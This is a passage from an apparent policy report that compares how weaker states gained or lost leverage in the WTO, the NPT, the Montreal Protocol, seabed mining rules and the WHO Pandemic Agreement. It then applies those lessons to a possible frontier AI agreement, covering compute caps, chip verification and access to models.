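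The services agreement has a similar procedure, and the United States used it during the gambling dispute. In 2007 it began to withdraw its gambling commitment and offered affected members better access in other services. By the end of the year, it had reached settlements with the EU, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua, which had brought the case. When the United States raised its tariffs above its bindings in 2025, it didn't use Article XXVIII, so its partners had no compensation talks to join.

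### Appeals that nobody can hear

A small member that wins a dispute may now not get as far as requesting retaliation. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, accusing the body of exceeding its mandate. WTO members can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so the losing side can appeal "into the void" and stop the case before any deadline for compliance begins.

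Weaker members can use this escape too, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case the EU brought against its ban on nickel ore exports. But the EU now has a law that lets it retaliate when an opponent blocks a case this way, and a country like Antigua would gain little from a similar law.

The Jakarta Post reported in late 2026 that members have nevertheless brought 55 new cases. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a myth that the system doesn't function, though she acknowledged the problem with appeals. She urged Indonesia to join the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which China, Brazil, the EU and others set up in 2020. When participants have disputes with each other, they agree to send any appeals to arbitrators, whose awards are binding. A small member that joins can get a final ruling against the EU or China, but the United States hasn't joined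 and can still appeal to block any panel ruling it loses.

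## Four technology treaties with unequal members

A country whose market offers little to others may still control something that stronger states care about. For example, it might be able to build nuclear weapons, or its doctors might be the first to find a new virus. Four treaties promise states without an advanced technology something in return for their cooperation on such matters. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) deals with weapons, the Montreal Protocol with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, one part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea with mining the ocean floor, and the Pandemic Agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO) with vaccines and medicines.

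A few states held most of the technology when each of these negotiations began. The treaties differed widely in what the other states gave, what they were promised in return, how much of that they received, and what kept them in the agreement.

### Giving up nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a weapon before 1967. All the others promise not to make or acquire one, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. Article VI requires every member to negotiate "in good faith" on nuclear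 disarmament.

The promises in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are hard to weigh against each other. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is missing from a plant. But Article VI, which requires members to negotiate on disarmament, has no deadline, so a government can sit in talks for years without giving anything up. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also conclude the negotiations, but it didn't set a date either.

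According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York*, cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology has worked relatively well, while disarmament has become the most fragile part of the bargain. The technology was worth most to countries that could afford reactors. Poorer members could get smaller benefits, such as IAEA help with radiotherapy or crop breeding.

Sharing more nuclear technology would have been risky, because the same equipment can serve civilian and military purposes. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India wasn't a party to the NPT, but exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightening their rules for NPT members as well. Developing members have complained about these limits ever since.

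Many members had a reason to stay that didn't depend on technology or disarmament. If two rivals would each want a bomb only because the other might build one, both are safer in a treaty that requires inspections of each, even if the nuclear powers give them nothing. Some of the countries most capable of building weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American military protection, which isn't part of the treaty.

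States outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty also had less access to nuclear technology. Members may supply nuclear material to states the treaty doesn't recognize as nuclear powers only under IAEA inspection, and from 1992 the supplier countries generally refused to sell to any such state that wouldn't open all its nuclear plants to inspectors. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which let it buy reactors and fuel for civilian use while keeping its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, so neither the offer of technology nor the threat of losing it was enough to stop them.

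Members without nuclear weapons had their best chance to bargain in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and a majority of members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, calls the 1995 conference a watershed. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty, and the other members agreed to one without a vote. In the same package, the members without nuclear weapons got promises of a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce arsenals. A separate resolution, which Arab states had sought, called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

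Governments finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it isn't in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't. The talks on bomb material never really started, and the Middle East zone doesn't exist. Members without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse. Renewing it every few years would have preserved that threat, but it could also have made governments unsure whether their neighbours would stay in and tempted some to prepare for the treaty's end.

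The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of this reduction followed the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, so it's hard to credit Article VI for it. Cuts have stagnated over the past decade (Uppsala University, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

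Members normally review the NPT every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. A major obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

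To find a text everyone could accept, negotiators had already dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START. The president of the conference then asked members to agree at least on improving the review process. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Most members had little part in the dispute over Iran. The consensus rule gave each of them a veto, but they couldn't use it to make the nuclear powers negotiate.

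In *A Broken Bargain?*, a guest essay for the nuclear-risk think tank BASIC, Alexis Cudey argues that governments increasingly treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate duties instead of two halves of an exchange. Cudey thinks a fourth consecutive failed review conference, in 2031, would confirm that the bargain no longer holds. That may be too pessimistic, since the conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement, and by the 2026 conference only North Korea had ever announced that it was leaving the treaty.

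Members may stay even if they aren't satisfied with what they received, though, because they want inspectors to keep watching their neighbours. Iran now puts that benefit in doubt. It is still a party, but it hasn't let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

### Paying countries to give up CFCs

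Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), coolants and propellants that they had barely begun to use. Rich countries made and consumed most of the world's CFCs. The first version of the treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year, and it let them increase their use up to that level in the meantime. It did not promise them a specific amount of money.

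China and India didn't sign. Together they used only a few per cent of the world's CFCs, but they had about two billion people, many of whom would soon want refrigerators. At 0.3 kilograms per person, which the treaty would have allowed for a time, they would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, compared with roughly 1.1 million tonnes for the whole world in 1986. The ozone layer could therefore have kept deteriorating even if rich countries had closed all their CFC plants.

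This gave the two countries bargaining power that their existing markets did not. Their threat was also credible because CFCs were cheap, the methods for making them were well known, and both governments wanted more refrigerators anyway. Tonga could have threatened to use only 30 tonnes at the same rate.

At a meeting in London in 1990, members agreed to phase CFCs out completely, by 2000 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. They also created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

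The Fund pays the extra cost of doing without the controlled chemicals. If a refrigerator factory has to spend $3 million on equipment for a different coolant, and the equipment will save it $500,000 in running costs, the Fund could pay $2.5 million. Developing and developed countries each hold half the seats on the committee that approves these grants. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group, so a donor can't attach conditions that all the recipients oppose.

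Since 1991, members have agreed budgets totaling more than $5 billion, including $965 million for 2024–26. Since 1990, the treaty has also allowed a developing member to notify the secretariat if it can't meet its targets because the funds or technology haven't arrived. The other members then decide what to do, and in the meantime they can't start compliance proceedings against it. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement later linked customs reforms to aid in much the same way.

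The treaty used trade restrictions as well as money to induce countries to join. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later rules covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and exports to those countries. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. The restrictions would have worried a country that exported cars or air conditioners more than one that made refrigerators for its own people. They also became harsher as membership grew, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's model of linked trade agreements.

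The largest users had reason to act even without these arrangements. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that following the treaty's limits would gain the United States about $1.4 trillion over the long run, even if no other country did the same, and would cost about $21 billion. Most of the gain came from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Such long-range figures are very uncertain, but the gain would exceed the cost even if it were a tenth of the estimate. The $240 million to bring in China and India was small compared with those benefits.

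Developing countries didn't get everything they asked for. Indian companies complained that the foreign owners of a leading substitute for CFCs wanted too much for the technology, and the treaty only promised transfers under "fair and most favourable conditions". The Fund also couldn't guarantee that every factory complied. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising for several years, even though countries were declaring almost no production. Measurements later showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

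Still, the Montreal Protocol is by far the most successful of the four treaties. Every UN member has joined, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances it covers.

### A duty to share mining technology, and its removal

Parts of the Pacific floor, four or five kilometres down, hold potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s, only companies from a few industrial countries were close to being able to mine them. Most other countries had no mining ships to offer, but they could agree to respect a company's exclusive right to a site. Companies wanted that right because they were unlikely to invest in a site that rivals could mine too.

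The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining. The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. The exchange would have worked as follows:

- A company applied for an area large enough for two mines. The Authority gave it one half and reserved the other for the Enterprise or developing countries.
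- The company promised to let the Enterprise buy the technology it used, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", if the Enterprise couldn't get it on the open market. A developing country that applied for the reserved half could claim the same right.
- The duty continued until ten years after the Enterprise had started commercial production.
- Member states would lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine.

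The convention also limited how much metal companies could take from the seabed, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

President Reagan refused to sign the convention. His government objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and voting rules under which the United States could be outvoted. In the final vote, 130 states supported the convention, 4 opposed it and 17 abstained, among them Britain and West Germany. The abstentions mattered more than their number because the abstaining states had most of the mining companies and would have paid most of the costs.

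Developing countries had hoped that linking the issue to others would prevent this. The convention was a single package that included rights of passage through straits, which the American navy badly wanted. But the United States announced in 1983 that it would treat the navigation rules as existing custom, which bound all countries whether or not they had signed. Other states had no practical way to close the straits to American ships alone. Eight industrial countries also agreed in 1984 not to license overlapping mining sites, which gave their companies part of the security that the Authority was meant to provide.

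By late 1993, sixty states had ratified the convention, nearly all of them developing countries. They would have had to run the Authority with hardly any members able to mine the seabed or fund its work. In July 1994, before the convention took effect, the UN General Assembly adopted a second agreement that changed the mining rules. It removed the duty to transfer technology, the production limits and the obligation to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The Enterprise must now look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority can only ask companies and their governments to cooperate.

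Germany, Japan and Britain joined within three years. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it. Removing the duty probably helped, since it had been one of the main objections. But metal prices had also fallen since the 1970s, and mining looked so distant that developing countries were giving up a benefit they might never have received.

The reserved sites remained, and they have given some very small states something to sell. A mining company needs a member state to sponsor it, and only a developing state or the Enterprise can use a reserved site. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, sponsors one subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and Tonga sponsors another. In 2021 Nauru also used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The Authority missed the 2023 deadline, but Nauru, which has almost no market, had set the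 agenda for an organisation of more than 160 members.

That advantage depends on companies needing the Authority's permission. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, and within days The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026, the United States shortened its procedure by letting companies apply for exploration and mining together. It argues that a state outside the convention may mine the high seas. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that nobody may mine there without the Authority's permission, and China and several European governments also objected.

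If investors and buyers accept an American permit, a company has less reason to pay Tonga to sponsor it. Convention members must not recognise mining rights acquired outside the system, so they could refuse to buy or process the metal. That would put pressure on the company if the main refining countries took part, but some of them may want the metal. The dispute isn't simply between rich and poor states. By late 2025, about 40 governments wanted a ban or a pause on seabed mining, including France, Germany and several Pacific islands, while Nauru wanted mining to go ahead.

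### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to WHO's laboratories. It had learned that a foreign company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians would have had to buy at a price many couldn't afford. The samples gave Indonesia something to trade with rich countries, and four years later WHO members agreed that companies using such influenza samples must give something in return, such as vaccines or money.

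After rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, developing countries sought a similar exchange for other diseases. The World Health Assembly, which includes all WHO members, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. No country voted against it, but eleven abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. Some of the eleven did so because the part on samples was unfinished, according to Third World Network. The United States had left the negotiations in January 2025, and it left WHO a year later.

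Under Article 12, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its current output of vaccines, tests and treatments for the disease available to WHO, which would distribute them according to risk and need. The manufacturer would have to donate at least 10 per cent of its output and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. It could sell the remaining 80 per cent as it liked.

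*Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that a fixed share was one of the developing countries' main requests. The 20 per cent share is modest, since close to half the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, although some of these countries, such as India, make vaccines themselves. It is also only a target, with "flexibility" for each manufacturer. The text that WHO sent to the Assembly doesn't define a participating manufacturer, so nobody can yet calculate how many doses the percentages would produce. Article 12 sets no percentage for health emergencies that fall short of a pandemic.

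Technology transfer was the last point negotiators settled. Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted stronger obligations. Article 11 calls on parties to promote transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". This outcome is close to that of the 1994 seabed agreement. Third World Network complains that most of the agreement outside the exchange of samples relies on voluntary commitments.

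Members are still negotiating the exchange's operating rules as an annex. Under the adopting resolution (WHO, 2025), governments can't sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, so no state is bound yet. Article 12 also requires all parts of the system to start at the same time, so developing countries don't have to hand over samples under the new system first and hope that the vaccines follow.

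Members missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. They mainly disagree about when someone who uses the samples or data takes on a legal obligation. Developed countries have pressed for rapid and sometimes anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, and have resisted making every user sign a standard contract. If nobody knows which company downloaded a genetic sequence, it will be difficult to ask that company for vaccines later.

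*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes how more than 80 states proposed model contracts in December 2025. The European Union and others replied that strict terms for everyone would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to find other sources. This worry is reasonable, because a laboratory that can get the same virus from a country outside the system does not need to sign a contract.

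The two sides put forward competing designs in July 2026. In the African countries' version, the country that provides a sample keeps control of it and of the raw data, and users accept binding terms early. The EU's version builds on existing laboratories and databases and gives different users different kinds of access. Both include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample, so officials could trace where a sequence came from. Buder considers the two designs a step towards an agreed text, though members adopted neither.

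Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegates at the September session saw their positions moving closer but reached no consensus. On 13 November, after another round, members repeated that they aim to finish the annex in time for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

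Even a finished annex could fail in a pandemic. Countries would hand over samples at the start, but vaccines would arrive months later, when every government wanted them for its own people. The contracts would bind manufacturers, but a government could still stop a shipment at the border, as India did with most of its COVID-19 vaccine exports in 2021.

Developing countries' bargaining power is also less secure than Indonesia's action suggests. Withholding samples works only until the virus reaches a country that shares them. Companies can also start work without a physical sample, as they did in early 2020 when they began designing COVID-19 vaccines from a genetic sequence scientists had posted online. A country that hides an outbreak also delays its own access to tests and treatments. Nobody knows where the next pandemic will begin, so each country has only a small chance of holding the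 sample others need. A common system pools those chances, which is probably why so many developing countries want one.

### Exchange, payment and exclusion compared

| Treaty | Exchange in kind | Side payments | Threat of exclusion | Interest that needed no exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | No weapons and open plants, for civilian technology and disarmament talks | Some technical aid | Limits on nuclear trade, waived for India | Neighbours also stay unarmed |
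| Montreal Protocol | Later deadlines for developing members | Over $5 billion agreed since 1991 | Limits on trade in CFCs and products containing them | The largest users gained by acting alone |
| Seabed rules | Consent to exclusive mining sites, for reserved sites and, until 1994, technology | Loans for the Enterprise, dropped in 1994 | Too weak to bring in the United States | Little, beyond avoiding rival claims |
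| Pandemic Agreement | Samples and data, for vaccines and medicines | Yearly contributions, amounts not agreed | Terms of access still in dispute | Early warning protects everyone |

Promises to share technology have a poor record in these treaties. The NPT did best, but largely where the recipient could pay. Under the others, companies owned the technology, and their governments either refused to compel them to share it or promised only to encourage them. Money was easier to deliver, because a government can pay from its own budget and the recipient can count what arrives. Under the Montreal Protocol, recipients could also delay meeting their own commitments if the money didn't come.

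Exclusion worked only when members could keep something from outsiders. Members could refuse to sell outsiders reactors or buy their refrigerators, but they couldn't keep American ships out of the straits, and they would struggle to withhold a genetic sequence once it was on the internet. Large outsiders could also win exceptions, as India did from the nuclear suppliers.

China and India did well in the ozone talks because they could have undone everyone else's work. Tonga had no such leverage, but it can draw on the same Fund under the same general rules. Similarly, when a large exporter negotiates a lower duty, the MFN rule extends it to a small exporter of the same product. A small state may therefore gain more from a powerful ally with similar needs than from anything it can offer, as long as the ally negotiates a rule that covers everyone rather than a private deal like Brazil's cotton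 settlement with the United States.

Shared interest is harder to observe than a payment, but it may have mattered more. The two treaties that almost every country has joined, the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, are also the two in which many members would have benefited from others' restraint even without a reward. In the seabed talks, the industrial states had little to gain from including other countries once they had settled their claims among themselves, and they joined the convention only after the parts they disliked most were removed.

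### What four chosen cases cannot prove

All four treaties reached an adopted text, so the comparison leaves out negotiations that failed earlier, such as those over the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, or the UN code of conduct on technology transfer that governments gave up on in 1985. If negotiators offered technology or money in those talks too, the four cases make such offers look more effective than they are.

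There are also more possible explanations than cases. The Montreal Protocol had a well-financed fund, but it also had few producers, affordable substitutes and clear benefits for the countries that paid. Nobody can tell from one success which of these was essential, or whether the fund would have worked on a problem that was more expensive to solve.

Comparing a treaty with its own earlier version removes some of these differences. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and joined once it included funding, which is fairly good evidence that the money mattered. But by 1990 scientists had also firmly linked CFCs to the hole in the ozone layer, and members had decided to end production, so anyone still relying on CFCs would soon have had trouble buying or selling them. The seabed rules also changed around the time that metal prices and the end of the Cold War changed what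 governments wanted.

It's even harder to know what the NPT prevented. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty may deserve much of the credit, but most of its members never tried to build a bomb, and some might have abstained for their own reasons. The Pandemic Agreement provides no evidence about compliance yet, because governments haven't been able to sign it.

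## What states could exchange in an agreement on frontier AI

Frontier AI is about as concentrated as seabed mining technology was when governments wrote the seabed mining rules. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and few companies outside the United States and China can afford that. But the companies that train these models depend on other countries for chipmaking machines, memory, electricity and customers. Some states without a frontier model therefore have plenty to bargain with, while others have almost nothing.

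### Who holds the models, chips and machines

The memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The estimate is based on a list of large chip clusters that the research group Epoch AI compiled in May 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the same American and Chinese shares for the 500 largest known clusters, which leaves 10 per cent for everyone else.

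Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a newer count based on who owns the chips rather than where they are, estimates that five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent.

China's share of AI computing power is two-thirds lower in the newer count than in the list from half a year earlier because the two use different methods. The older list covers clusters that researchers could find, while the newer count starts from chip sales. The clusters in Abecassis and colleagues' chart add up to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, whereas Google alone has about 5 million. The 75 per cent estimate therefore comes from a small sample. The newer count leaves out smuggled chips and those that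 Chinese companies rent abroad. Both show a clear American lead, but negotiators would struggle to divide a global limit using figures that differ threefold for China.

American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations panel. Almost all the leading general-purpose models came from American and Chinese companies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the American think tank CNAS, counts 21 national projects elsewhere that were training smaller models from scratch by June 2026. Developers often don't own their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A developer, the owner of its chips and the building that houses them could therefore fall under three different governments.

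Chip-making is even more concentrated, but much of it happens outside the two leading countries. The panel lists three steps at which one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs AI chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect China's AI chip output in 2026 to be only 1 or 2 per cent of America's.

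Nobody has counted every AI data centre in the world. The best substitute is an Oxford census of public cloud services, which rent computing to anyone. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training models. About 160 countries therefore had none for hire, though some probably have a few in private clusters or government supercomputers, which the census leaves out. The census method also shows which types of chip a country has but not how many, according to OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. Low-income countries clearly have very little computing capacity. The World Bank put their share of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to several customers, at under 0.1 per cent in June 2025.

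### What the other states could offer

| What a state holds | Who has it | Who would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| A step in making chips | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea | The United States and China, to buy the product or to deny it to each other |
| Minerals | Australia | Chip-making countries that want an alternative to Chinese processing |
| Electricity and building sites | Canada, United Arab Emirates | Developers that are short of power |
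| Capital | Norway | Companies and governments building data centres |
| Data | India | Developers that need medical records or text in local languages |
| Customers | European Union | Companies that sell AI services |
| Permission to build | Ireland | Developers that want a site there |
| A vote | Tonga | Rival powers that want support for their rules |

A count of data centres can understate what a state has to trade. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in South Korea. Yet the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, and developers everywhere need it. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes the common view that every state except the United States and China depends on one or both of them. The United States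 also depends on other states, because it couldn't quickly replace Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chip factories.

Getting a data centre running quickly may be the most valuable thing a host country can offer. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $540 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. These figures predate the war in the Gulf, and in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates.

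Hosts also gain some control. They can tax a data centre, inspect it or order it to close, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of the world's supply could give a country leverage if it could credibly shut that share down. But Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and warn that hosting a data centre doesn't guarantee control if a foreign company runs it. Refusing a new data centre is simpler than controlling an existing one. Ireland's grid operator paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028 to protect the electricity supply, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres may use power equal to 1.3 bn people*. But a developer can usually build elsewhere, so one country's refusal is worth much only when good sites are scarce.

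Skilled people are harder for a state to offer in a trade. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of them may already work for American companies, and a government can't promise them to anyone. Access to customers is closer to a traditional trade concession. The European Union can let foreign companies sell AI services on condition that they follow its rules, and companies that refused would lose income.

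Tonga has a small market to offer, but its vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as China's. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States is building a supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica, so both have some reason to seek other governments' support. But a vote is worth little if the states with the AI chips can ignore the result. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

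Comoros and São Tomé and Príncipe are probably among the countries with the least to offer. They have tiny markets, small power grids and no part in chip-making. Comoros can offer its vote and promises not to do certain things. Poverty alone doesn't put a country in this position. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is also very poor, but it mines most of the world's cobalt.

### How AI commitments differ from tariffs

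Few AI commitments have all the advantages that make the bicycle duty in the first section easy to trade. Country A can cut the duty by a little or a lot, depending on what B offers in return. The rate is published, and B's exporters will notice at customs if A charges too much. A can raise the duty again if B cheats, and B's bicycle makers can estimate what the cut is worth to them.

| Commitment | Can states divide it? | Can they measure it? | Can they check it? | Can they withdraw it without lasting loss? | Does the partner value it? |
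|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff cut | Yes | Yes | Yes, at customs | Mostly | Yes |
| Cap on training compute | Yes | Roughly | Only with inspections or chip tracking | No, because a cheat keeps its lead | Only from a state that could exceed it |
| Supply of chips | Yes | Yes | Partly, because of smuggling | Only future deliveries | Yes |
| Online use of a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the supplier | Yes, but it may fear a cut-off |
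| A copy of a model | Hardly | Yes | Further copies are hard to trace | No | Yes |
| Inspection rights | Yes | Visits, but not what inspectors learn | Refusals are obvious, hidden sites are not | Visits can stop, but inspectors keep what they learned | Only if it suspects something |

A cap on training compute would limit the number of calculations used to train one model. If a company runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip averages 40 per cent of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁶ would stop the company after 29 days. Governments could negotiate that number as finely as they negotiate an import duty. But unlike a duty, a fixed cap would become less restrictive as developers learned to train better models with the same amount of computation. Abecassis and colleagues mention that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France got fairly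 close to the leading models while spending less.

Checking a cap is much harder than checking a duty, because an outsider can't see the calculations. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't know how China uses its chips without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers sent over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, a mixture of H100s and older, slower A100s. Even if they were all A100s, a single buyer with all of them could exceed the cap in this example in about three months.

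*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting each AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how its owner had used it. An international body would oversee the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres. As one of several safeguards, it might closely examine one in a thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 rigged devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With ten rigged devices, it would be 1 per cent. Sampling therefore works better against forbidden training, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough.

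States could also trade inspection rights. A government can choose how many sites to open, and other states will know if it turns inspectors away. But inspectors keep what they learn, so a company might fear that they would take its training methods home. Inspection rights are worth more when other states are suspicious of the host, so the United States might concede a lot to inspect a Chinese computing cluster, while no state would concede anything to inspect Tonga.

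### When withdrawal doesn't work as a sanction

A tariff cut delivers its benefits over years, so the threat to withdraw it can deter a partner from breaking the agreement. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a year to a country for five years, and the country breaks the agreement after the first year. If the supplier provides the model online, it can still withhold access worth $4 billion. If it has handed over the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model), it can withhold only later versions. The United Nations panel notes that the producer of a model with published weights can't revoke access or monitor its use, and that others can remove its safeguards.

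Losing later versions may still hurt a business. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that published models trail the best closed ones by about three months on some capabilities and more than six months overall, so a customer without updates would soon fall further behind. But a government or criminal group that wants to attack a power grid may find last year's model good enough. Refusing updates is therefore a poor sanction when the danger lies in the model a partner already has, though it is reasonable when the partner wants a competitive product.

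A supplier can only partly withdraw access to chips. It can stop new deliveries, as happened when tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports to China, but the chips it has already sold keep working. A remote lock would let it disable those too. Buyers would worry that the supplier might use the lock in an unrelated dispute, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit flaws in such a mechanism to restrict another's chips.

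A supplier can end online access to frontier AI overnight, while a country that gave up its own AI programme in return for that access would take years to rebuild it. Hosting the supplier's data centre would give the country some protection, because the supplier would risk losing an expensive building if it cut off access.

If one state cheats on a training cap for a year, the other can leave the cap and resume training, but it starts a year behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that early leads grow, because better models bring in revenue and help build their successors. A wronged WTO member can withdraw equivalent concessions, but it's hard to see what would be equivalent to a year's lead in AI.

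### Three purposes an agreement could have

In an agreement to limit frontier AI development, states would mainly trade restraint for restraint. The United States would hold back because China did, and every other country would be safer whether or not it had signed. As in the coalition model, states with nothing to contribute wouldn't change how many others contributed. Chip suppliers would matter, though, because they could refuse to supply anyone who rejected the limits.

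Common safety standards, such as testing models before release and reporting accidents, would give more countries a role. Governments of large markets could refuse models that hadn't passed the tests. Smaller countries could help design the tests, because models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text. The UN panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money. Testers in Kenya could find weaknesses that a Californian company would miss, though the company might not pay much for their help. Countries would also benefit from adopting the standards themselves, just as they benefit from speeding up their own customs clearance.

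An agreement on shared access would be more like a club, because members could exclude states that didn't pay. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build a frontier model together. They project the cost of a leading training run rising from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Training costs the same however many people use the model, but the cost of running it depends on use. Adding Tonga would cost the founders only the computing that Tongans use, whereas an extra player in the common-pot game took a full share. Small states might be cheap to include, but the founders would still have to decide whether to admit them without payment.

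### Whether limits need states that can't build frontier AI

There is a good case for leaving most states out of an agreement to limit development:

1. The dangers that the limits address come from training the most capable models.
2. Training such a model takes a large number of advanced chips.
3. A few states have most of those chips or control the supply of new ones.
4. If those states obey the limits and supply nobody who rejects them, no one else can exceed them.
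5. Each extra member makes talks slower and may demand payment or block decisions.

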